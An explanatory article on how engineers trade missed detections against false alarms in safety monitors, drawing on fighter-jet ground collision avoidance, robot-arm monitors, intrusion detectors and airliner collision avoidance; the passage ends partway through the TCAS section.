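# Missed detections and false alarms in safety monitors for autonomous systems, and how acceptable rates are set during design

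## Two ways a safety monitor can be wrong

A safety monitor is a component that watches an autonomous system while it operates and overrides it when an action looks likely to cause harm. Engineers fit monitors to fighter jets, airliners, cars, factory robots and, more recently, language models, mostly because what they monitor is too complicated to prove safe in advance. It may be a neural network, a very large program, or a human pilot who can lose consciousness. A monitor can make two errors: letting an unsafe action through or interrupting a safe one. Designers can usually make one error less frequent by accepting more of the other, but they can rarely eliminate both, so someone has to decide during design how often each may happen.

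### Primary controller, monitor and backup action

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the usual arrangement in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which may be a pilot, a program or a learned model, proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against the current state of the system. If the action passes, it goes through unaltered; otherwise the monitor triggers a simple, trusted backup action, such as braking, stopping or pulling up. This appeals to engineers because most of what they must prove concerns the monitor and the backup action, which are simple, and they need not repeat the proof each time someone updates the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

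The monitor has to predict harm, because once harm is visible it is too late to prevent. A car driving straight at a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall can still stop, but a car 20 metres away will hit it even if it brakes immediately. The safe set is the collection of states from which the backup action can still prevent harm, and here its boundary is 25 metres from the wall. The monitor has to act earlier if there is latency, which is the time from the start of a dangerous condition to the moment the backup action takes effect. With half a second of latency, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect, so the monitor has to act at 35 metres.

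For a car approaching a wall, an engineer can write the safety boundary as a formula before the car moves. For complicated systems this is often impossible, so the monitor runs a simulation instead. At each step, it computes where the proposed action would put the system, simulates the backup action from that point, and allows the proposed action only if the simulated backup ends in a safe state. The prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

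The safe set depends on both the machine's state and the backup action. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RESCUE*, using simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the full state of the simulation at regular checkpoints during each attempt at a task, then replayed the failed attempts from every checkpoint. Of 66 failures by one model, only 14 contained a checkpoint from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go if it was gripping, backs off and tries again. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the script cut the number of recoverable failures from 50 out of 51 to 43. Changing the backup action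 therefore moves the boundary of the safe set, which changes the point at which an alarm counts as late.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Statisticians would call the monitor's job a hypothesis test. The default hypothesis is that nothing unsafe is about to happen, and the monitor intervenes when the evidence is strong enough to reject it.

| | Nothing unsafe was about to happen | The system was about to become unsafe |
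| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor does not intervene | Correct | Missed detection (Type II error), probability β |
| Monitor intervenes | False alarm (Type I error), probability α | Correct |

α is the share of safe situations in which the monitor intervenes, and β is the share of unsafe situations in which it does not. Neither is the share of alarms that are false, which is a very different number.

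The plain names for the two errors are safer than the numbered labels, because sources number the errors inconsistently. The table follows the one in Hobbs and colleagues, but the sentence that introduces that table lists the two types in the opposite order. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses "Type 1" for a failure to act and "Type 2" for an unneeded action, the reverse of the statistical convention.

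Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter jets. A lift whose sensor misses a person in the doorway can injure someone, while a lift that refuses to close its doors for no reason only makes its passengers take the stairs, so β must be very small and α can be fairly large. In a fighter jet with automatic ground collision avoidance, α must be very small, since an unneeded pull-up interrupts the mission and a pilot who no longer trusts the system can switch it off. A missed detection in a jet can kill the pilot, and false alarms are serious partly because they lead to misses later, once the system is off.

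### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor combines its sensor readings into a single score, with higher scores meaning more danger. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 in safe situations and 3 in unsafe ones. The spread represents sensor noise and anything else that makes the score an imprecise measure of danger. The monitor intervenes whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

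With the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two centres, 6.7% of safe situations score above it and 6.7% of unsafe ones score below it. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6%, but the monitor then misses 31% of unsafe situations. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, and the full set of pairs is the monitor's operating curve. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor to another point on this curve. Engineers usually plot detections against false alarms and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

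Reducing both error rates at once requires better information. If the designer halves the noise, so that both bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the midpoint threshold lies three standard deviations from each centre instead of one and a half, and both error rates fall to 0.13%, about a fiftieth of their previous values. An error target therefore means little until the designer has fixed the sensor noise the monitor must withstand.

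### What each error costs, and how rare danger is

To choose a point on the curve, a designer needs the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, the cost of a missed detection, C_MD, and the base rate p, which is the proportion of unsafe situations among all those the monitor judges.

Suppose the monitor reads a score s. Let f₀(s) be the density of that score among safe situations and f₁(s) its density among unsafe ones. Intervening is a mistake only if the situation was safe, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) · f₀(s) · C_FA. Holding back is a mistake only if the situation was unsafe, so its expected cost is proportional to p · f₁(s) · C_MD. Intervening is the cheaper choice when holding back would cost more, which rearranges to:

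f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − p) · C_FA / (p · C_MD)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this score is in an unsafe situation than in a safe one. The right side, which doesn't depend on the sensor, increases as danger becomes rarer or false alarms become more harmful. A larger right side means a higher threshold.

In the running example, the likelihood ratio is e^(3s − 4.5), which equals 1 at a score of 1.5 and about 20 at a score of 2.5. If one situation in a thousand is unsafe (p = 0.001), a threshold of 1.5 is right when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 2.5 is right when a miss is about 50 times as bad. Anyone who sets a threshold has in effect decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if they never wrote the ratio down.

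Getting the ratio wrong can make a monitor worse than having none. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003), a study of software that watches computer networks for attacks, scores a detector by its expected cost per decision, (1 − p)α + Cpβ, where C is the cost of a miss measured in false alarms. In the running example, with C = 50 and p = 0.001, the expected cost per decision is 0.05 without a monitor, about 0.02 with a threshold of 2.5, and 0.07 with a threshold of 1.5.

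The base rate also determines how likely an alarm is to be real. With p = 0.001 and the threshold at 1.5, a million situations include 1,000 unsafe ones, of which the monitor catches 933, and 999,000 safe ones, of which it interrupts about 66,700. Only about 1 alarm in 72 is real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 93% of unsafe situations and 93% of safe ones.

| Threshold | Noise (standard deviation) | False alarms, α | Missed detections, β | Real alarms when p = 0.001 |
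| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1 in 72 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 31% | 1 in 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 3 in 7 |

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) makes the same point with an imaginary scanner for air cargo. The scanner detects 90% of explosives and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless items. If 1% of items contain a bomb, only 15% of its alarms are real. Cazares sees this as the source of an ongoing disagreement between developers, who judge the scanner to be good from its α and β, and operators, who mostly see false alarms and may start to ignore them. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) likewise concludes that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will precede one, even when the system is sensitive and its false-alarm rate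 is low.

At some base rates, a given detector is not worth consulting. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated these rates for one intrusion detector, assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. If fewer than about one session in 15 million is an attack, the cheapest policy is to ignore every alarm. If more than about seven in a thousand are, it is cheapest to treat every session as an attack. In a 1998 test that simulated the traffic of an Air Force base, 43 of 660,000 sessions were attacks, which falls between those limits. The best setting at that rate caught 72% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.015%. Ulvila and Gaffney also argue against the common practice of ranking detectors by the area under the operating curve, because the area does not reflect costs or base rates.

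Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this accounting to their robot arms and got a sobering answer. In their setup an alarm stops the attempt and resets the arm for a fresh one. Stopping a doomed attempt saves the time it would have wasted, and stopping a good one costs a reset plus another attempt. Setting the savings equal to the losses gives a break-even false-alarm rate:

break-even α = [p / (1 − p)] × (average saving per failed attempt) / (cost of one false alarm)

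One of the monitors raised an alarm when the robot's arm stopped making progress. The robot failed 13.7% of attempts, and the monitor flagged 88% of those failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. It therefore saved about 0.08 of a reset per failure, while each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model controlling the robot.

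These percentages do not carry over to monitors that prevent injuries. Every failure in the experiment was a time-out in a simulator, so a miss only wasted a little time, and the researchers chose how heavily to weigh that time. If a miss had wrecked the arm, the acceptable false-alarm rate would have been far higher. The dependence on base rate and backup action does carry over. Another monitor was worth using on a weakened robot that failed 34% of its attempts. Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the excess loss by a factor of 3 to 13, though not enough to show a clear benefit over never intervening.

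The experiment also shows that a monitor's actual false alarm rate can be far from the intended one. The researchers set each threshold on calibration data (recorded cases with known outcomes), aiming for false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. On new attempts, the false alarm rate was 7.25% for the progress monitor and averaged 26.5% for a monitor that read the network's internal activity.

### Per decision, per hour, per dangerous encounter

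All rates in the running example are per decision, but standards and test reports often use other denominators. A false-alarm requirement may be a number per hour of operation, and a missed-detection requirement may be a probability per dangerous encounter. Converting between these denominators requires information beyond the error rates.

Suppose the monitor, with its threshold at 2.5, makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the decisions are independent, a false-alarm rate α of 0.6% per decision means about 220 false alarms an hour. But real sensor errors tend to persist. If the noise changes only once every ten seconds, there are only 360 independent draws an hour and about two false alarms. The hourly figures differ by a factor of a hundred, even though the threshold and α are the same.

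Misses become more common when errors persist from one check to the next. Suppose the monitor can check for a danger five times before the backup action becomes useless, and each check has a 31% chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, all five checks fail in about 0.3% of dangerous encounters, but if a single error persists through all five, the monitor misses 31%.

Comparing the two error rates directly is even worse, because they don't show how often each error occurs. At this threshold the monitor has a 31% miss rate and a 0.6% false alarm rate. If the vehicle has one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one about every 3,200 hours, but it may raise 220 false alarms an hour.

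For some monitors, the per-decision false-alarm rate α has no natural definition. Cazares gives the example of a detector that travels along a road searching for buried bombs. False alarms are easy to count, but calculating α also requires counting the occasions when the detector correctly did nothing, and that count depends on whether the road is divided into lengths of ten metres, one metre or one centimetre. Cazares recommends counting false alarms per hour, per unit of area or per metre of road instead.

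Recent work on learned systems often measures error rates per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step, and the missed-detection risk as the probability that it never flags an unsafe one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) covers systems with a barrier certificate, a mathematical function meant to show that the system stays in a safe region. Its experiments cap the probability of any false alarm in a 400-step run at 5%. If the steps are independent, that allows a false-alarm probability of about 0.013% per step. A designer who mistook the 5% for a per-step limit would get a false alarm in practically every run.

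So a requirement for a monitor has to include more than a missed-detection rate and a false-alarm rate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, lists what should be specified for each monitored condition: the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. A reader needs the update rate and the deadline to convert an error rate per decision into one per encounter.

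### Adding a second channel

A designer who cannot make one monitor good enough may install several and combine their outputs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts, divide the monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. When several monitors watch for the same danger, the designer must also choose a voting rule, and a rule that reduces missed detections increases false alarms, and vice versa.

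Ulvila and Gaffney give the formulas for two independent channels. If either one can trigger the response, the combined system misses only when both miss, so the miss rate is β = β₁β₂. The false alarm rate, α = α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, is nearly the sum of the two channels' rates. If both must agree, the formulas swap. If each channel has a 1% rate for each type of error, letting either one trigger the response yields about 2% false alarms and 0.01% misses, and requiring both to agree yields the reverse. Requiring two votes out of three cuts both error rates to about 0.03% but needs a third channel.

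The best rule for combining two detectors depends on the base rate, just as the best threshold does. For two copies of their intrusion detector, with the same cost ratio of 500, Ulvila and Gaffney found it best to require both alarms when fewer than about 2.5 sessions in a million were attacks, and to respond to either alarm above that rate. At the attack rate of the 1998 test, responding to either alarm cut the expected cost to less than a third of a single detector's. Cazares's cargo-scanning example requires both alarms. A second, more expensive scanner examines only the 590 items that the first one flagged and confirms 113, of which 88 contain explosives. This raises the share of alarms that are real from 15% to 78% and lowers the detection rate from 90% to 88%.

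This arithmetic assumes that the channels err independently, and they usually don't. Littlewood and Rushby point to experiments in which separate versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would allow. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands therefore do not make a system that fails once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby favour the explanation that some situations are harder than others, so one channel's failure is evidence of a hard case, in which the other channel is more likely to fail too. Channels may also fail together because they share a sensor or a mistaken requirement.

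If even one in ten of each channel's errors comes from a cause that affects every channel at once, using several channels reduces errors much less than it would if their errors were independent.

| Voting rule | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | Misses, one error in ten shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two triggers | 2% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
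| Both must agree | 0.01% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Misses under "either triggers" go up elevenfold, and no number of extra channels can push them below the shared 0.1%.

Littlewood and Rushby propose a partial solution to this problem, which grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. There, a software channel of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired channel can each shut the reactor down. Someone might plausibly claim that the simple channel is free of faults, though not the software. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. Assessors can therefore multiply the probability that the software channel fails by the probability that the simple channel contains a fault to get an upper bound on the failure rate of the pair. They still have to add a term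 for mistakes common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that this term is very hard to estimate.

In their analysis of a monitor that watches a primary controller, an unsafe failure gets through only if the controller fails and the monitor is flawed, so the risk from misses is the product of two small probabilities. The risk from false alarms is not reduced in this way, because the monitor can trip at any moment of normal operation. They suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that causes misses may be good enough, but that the chance of a flaw that causes false alarms should be closer to one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or testing has shown that the monitor rarely trips.

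Littlewood and Rushby discuss two incidents, one for each kind of error. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel alarm, but its warning computer ignored that alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this condition was probably meant to avoid false alarms. One of the two fuel computers had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, but the system still rated it as the healthier of the two, so the warning computer gave no low-fuel warning.

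The other case is American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997. A monitor on that Airbus A300 treated any roll rate reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. Engineers call this a nuisance activation, which is an unneeded intervention by a monitor that is working as designed. An erroneous activation, by contrast, results from a fault such as bad sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a better monitor was possible there, and suggest that the designers should have considered a fault-tolerant bus or checksums on the data instead.

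## Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 above Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "pull up", and his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover, but he could not respond. As the instructor called for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the pilot came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The jet came out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues reconstruct the event in detail, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* gives the date.

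Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the ground collision avoidance system to prevent what the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Air Force statistics quoted by Lockheed Martin, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Here the pilot is the primary controller, the software is the monitor and the pull-up is the backup action. The designers ranked avoiding false alarms above preventing collisions.

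### How the monitor decides when to pull up

Before take-off the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on that map, and the monitor keeps computing the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a NASA briefing on the test programme, divides this predicted path into phases. The aircraft first carries on as before for a short delay, then the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls at 5 g, and finally the aircraft climbs away in a straight line. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, its available thrust and what it is carrying.

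The monitor also needs the height of the ground along the predicted path. It collects the stored heights in a fan or circle around the path, sorts them by distance from the aircraft, and keeps only the highest in each distance band. The result is a simple terrain profile in which a peak off to one side counts as if it lay directly on the path. This prevents some missed detections but causes some early pull-ups.

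The monitor does nothing as long as the predicted path stays above this profile plus a buffer. When the path dips into the buffer, the monitor checks that its inputs are healthy and commands the recovery. The autopilot hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point.

The buffer has to cover everything the calculation may get wrong. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which documents an open-source version for civil aircraft, gives four components and puts their total at only a couple of hundred feet:

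- own-state error, such as a wrong altitude from satellite navigation;
- prediction error, which is the gap between the modelled recovery and the one the aircraft really flies;
- terrain-data error, where the stored map differs from the ground;
- processing delay, which is the height lost while the computer works and passes its command to the autopilot.

If the allowance for any of these is too small, some recoveries will start too late to work, which counts as a missed detection. If it is too large, the aircraft will pull up too early.

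The four components behave differently. An error in the aircraft's position can last through a whole dive, so repeating the check many times a second does little to catch it. A terrain-data error stays at one location, so every jet that dives at the same badly mapped hill faces the same false alarm or missed detection. Processing delay can only make the aircraft lose height, so designers can include the expected delay in the predicted path, as Skoog's first phase does, and use the buffer only for variation in the delay.

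Prediction error is the component that designers can reduce most directly by testing. The FAA VAIL Project recommends recording real or simulated recoveries, fitting the model to some of them and checking it against the rest to detect whether it has only memorised its calibration data. Skoog lists the first aim of the F-16 flights as measuring how much the navigation solution, the terrain data and the autopilot's precision each contributed to the total error. A smaller total error allows a smaller buffer, which reduces early pull-ups without adding misses.

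### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Skoog presents this order as a finding from 22 years of work on a modified F-16. That work involved more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries, one of which saved the test aircraft in 1995.

"Do no harm" mainly concerns erroneous activations. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failed inertial navigation system could cause the autopilot to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also does not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high.

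"Do not interfere" rules out nuisance activations, such as a recovery during landing or a pull-up before an attentive pilot would have made one. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) confirm in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that preventing nuisance activations ranked above recovering the aircraft.

Each of these exclusions deliberately accepts some missed detections. If a pilot is about to hit the ground while flying too slowly, the system gives notice that the speed is too low for a recovery and does not attempt one. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* states the principle that the system does nothing if it is uncertain whether intervening helps or whether the danger is real.

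The three requirements, as Hobbs and colleagues give them, contain no probabilities, although designers of civil versions later specified numerical failure rates. For the F-16, a nuisance came to be defined by a time threshold.

### How "do not interfere" became 1.5 seconds

Engineers had previously defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but a height that is dangerously low in a steep dive can be safe in a shallow one. The Auto GCAS team instead measured time available, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. At zero, the aircraft would scrape the ground even if the recovery started immediately.

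In 1995, the team ran a flight study to find out how much time available was acceptable to pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and triggered an aggressive recovery when they reached their comfort limit. After each run they rated the timing of the recovery, its aggressiveness and their anxiety. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the anxiety rating showed whether a pilot had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than intended. From these runs the team settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and a recovery that begins with less time available counts as nuisance-free.

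Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget. They argue that its length is the same for all aircraft because the criterion also requires an aggressive recovery, which already reflects what a particular aircraft can do. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) formalize the criterion in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*. The aircraft's height above the terrain must exactly equal the buffer at its closest point to the ground, and at least one control command must be at its maximum until that point. A gentle pull-up that starts early fails both conditions even if it avoids the ground.

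Rough arithmetic shows why time works better than height. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 400 knots, or 675 feet per second, with its wings already level, and about 4 g of its 5 g pull bends its path upwards. The path is roughly an arc of radius r = v²/(4g), about 3,540 feet. The aircraft loses r(1 − cos γ) of height while levelling out from a dive at angle γ, plus v sin γ for each second it waits before pulling up.

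| Dive angle | Lowest height at which the pull can start | Height with 1.5 seconds available | Time taken up by a 200-foot buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 50 feet | 230 feet | 1.7 seconds |
| 30° | 470 feet | 980 feet | 0.6 seconds |
| 60° | 1,770 feet | 2,650 feet | 0.3 seconds |

A monitor that pulled up at a fixed height would need to do so at 1,770 feet or higher to save the jet in the 60-degree dive. With the same setting, it would take control nearly 15 seconds earlier than necessary in the 10-degree dive. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 programme accepted this kind of trade when it kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

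The last column of the table matters for the design because the buffer has to fit within the 1.5-second nuisance limit. The buffer makes the recovery start early enough to absorb errors, and the limit restricts how early it may start. Amy Burns, the programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that her team designed the F-16 system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available, which leaves some room on both sides. Pilots' tolerance for early recoveries also limits the permitted sensor error. If the four components of the buffer add up to more than 1.5 seconds of flight, the designers need better data or a faster computer.

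The criterion has two weaknesses. The study measured when alert pilots, who knew they were diving at the ground as part of a test, chose to pull up, which is not quite the same as how early an automatic recovery must be to annoy a pilot on a combat mission. A single figure also hides differences between pilots, since one who is content to wait until one second remains would object to a recovery at 1.4 seconds. Activating with 0.8 seconds or less remaining gives some protection against both problems.

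Testing so close to the ground was also hard. Skoog describes dives over smooth terrain that began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and worked down to three, two and then 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached their comfort limit. The plan used a high-fidelity simulation for its predictions and the flights to check the simulation. Because the plan allowed no value below 1.5 seconds in these dives, much of the evidence about the last second had to come from the simulation.

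### Two protection levels and an off switch

Pilots can choose between two buffer settings. "Norm" has buffers adequate for most flying. "Min" shrinks them so that pilots can fly very low without nuisance pull-ups, in exchange for less protection. The table suggests why one setting would not do. At 400 knots, a 200-foot buffer uses up the entire 1.5 seconds in any dive shallower than about 11 degrees, and low-level flying is full of shallow dives. (The 200 feet is the civil figure, and the fighter's own buffers may differ.)

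Choosing "min" changes the threshold in flight. That is reasonable if the pilot has information that the monitor lacks, such as a plan to fly close to the ground for the next ten minutes. But if the pilot later becomes disoriented, the smaller buffer is still in force and gives less protection.

Pilots can also turn the system off, even though it is meant for people who may lose consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. The "min" setting may also help, since it gives an irritated pilot an alternative to "off".

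### Why false alarms came first

The off switch is also the main reason for the order of the requirements. In a psychological study of the system's development, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably cause pilots to switch it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog et al., 1998) identifies excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the warning systems of the time, because pilots quickly learned to tune the warnings out or turn the systems off.

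Let q be the share of would-be collisions that occur while the monitor is off, and β the missed-detection rate while it is on. The monitor then prevents a share (1 − β)(1 − q) of would-be collisions. A monitor that is always on and misses 2% prevents 98%. One that misses 0.5% but is off for a fifth of would-be collisions prevents 0.995 × 0.8, or about 80%. To prevent more than the first monitor, the second would have to be off for less than about 1.5% of them.

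This result depends on misses already being rare. Cutting the miss rate from 2% to 0.5% can prevent at most 1.5 more collisions in a hundred, so the gain disappears if pilots switch the system off even slightly more often. If a design missed 30% of collisions and a lower threshold could cut that to 10%, the change would be worthwhile even if pilots then turned the system off a fifth of the time. Reducing false alarms first is therefore good advice when a monitor already misses few collisions, but it could be bad advice when misses are common.

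The calculation may also understate the harm from pilots switching the system off, because it assumes they do so at random. They are more likely to do it when flying low, where nuisance pull-ups happen and the risk of collision is higher. If the fifth of flying time with the system off contained half of the would-be collisions, the more sensitive monitor would prevent only about 50% of them.

It is harder to establish how often pilots switch off a monitor because of false alarms. Burns told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Pilots did ignore or disable systems that warned too early. But a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so the flat accident rate doesn't show how much of the failure was due to false alarms. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts the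 total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and the F-16 over Arizona lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

Warnings must also leave time for the pilot to react, so they have to come earlier than an automatic recovery, close to or before the moment when an attentive pilot would have pulled up anyway. Removing the need for the pilot to react therefore reduces both missed detections and false alarms. For this reason, the improvement since 2014 is hard to credit to better nuisance avoidance alone.

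Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 to 60 minutes each, and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it had been shown to avoid false alarms. The pilots also valued knowing how reliable it was, recognising the manoeuvre from their own training, and seeing two arrows on the head-up display that close on each other as a recovery approaches. This is good evidence of what test pilots care about, but the study collected only opinions. It did not record how often pilots switched the system off, and squadron pilots may be more or less forgiving of false alarms.

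Laboratory experiments mostly support the designers. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, carrying on with other work while it stays silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had people do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

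False alarms do not always lead people to ignore real ones, at least when trained people can check the alarm against their own understanding of the situation. In a 2009 field study of air traffic controllers, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, and the share differed widely between control centres. Controllers in the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

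Neither study matches the F-16 closely. Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself and doesn't need the pilot to comply, so distrust can do harm only if the pilot overrides the system or has already turned it off. But a false alert probably distracts a controller for a few moments, while a false pull-up takes control of the aircraft from its pilot at 5 g, which seems a much stronger reason to turn the system off. A false pull-up can also be dangerous in itself. Air Force Magazine notes that it could cause a mid-air collision, and the FAA VAIL Project warns that repeated nuisance pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. These dangers would be a reason to keep false alarms very rare even if pilots always tolerated them.

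Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots might trust the system too much. Pilots who believe that it will always prevent a crash might fly more aggressively, and the arrows on the display could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. This would lead to more dangerous dives. But if the monitor prevents 98% of collisions, pilots would have to make dangerous dives 50 times as often to cancel the benefit.

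### Saves and misses in service

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli division, gave the same figures as minimums when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-16 totals exclude at least one F-22, which was reportedly upside down over Alaska when its software intervened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes that as the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter.

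For missed detections, the commonly cited figure is that Auto GCAS prevents 98% of collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design goal based on historical accidents, so it is not a rate measured in service. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 has not had a ground collision in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. This can only be true of aircraft that had the software, because two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, after installation had begun. A pilot whom Auto GCAS saved soon afterwards wrote that it might have prevented both crashes.

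Even if there have been no misses, the record is too short to confirm the design figure. A monitor that missed 10% of dangerous dives would still have a 28% chance of catching twelve out of twelve. The saves also provide no information about false alarms. The system is required to record data on every activation, so the Air Force should be able to count the unneeded ones, but the totals that it and Lockheed Martin publish include only saves.

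## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Unlike terrain, another aircraft can turn, climb or level off at any moment, so a monitor that guards against mid-air collisions has to predict what two crews will do next. Airliners have carried such a monitor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), since the 1990s, and it is now compulsory on large transport aircraft worldwide. The airliner version of its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives pilots the same set of instructions and differs mainly in how its designers decided when to alert. Engineers tuned the TCAS thresholds by hand over decades. For ACAS X, they specify how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the alert rule from those values.

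TCAS and ACAS X issue alerts to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed, but they don't fly the aircraft. The pilots are therefore the primary controller and also have to carry out the backup action. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of ACAS X's designers, reports that both systems are accepted international standards and that TCAS will stay in use well after ACAS X arrives.

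### Thresholds tuned by hand

TCAS estimates the time left until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. An alert becomes possible when this estimate, called tau, falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also too close in height, or soon will be. *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems* (Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues, 2016) starts from the largest thresholds in TCAS, which are 35 seconds, 1.1 nautical miles and 800 feet.

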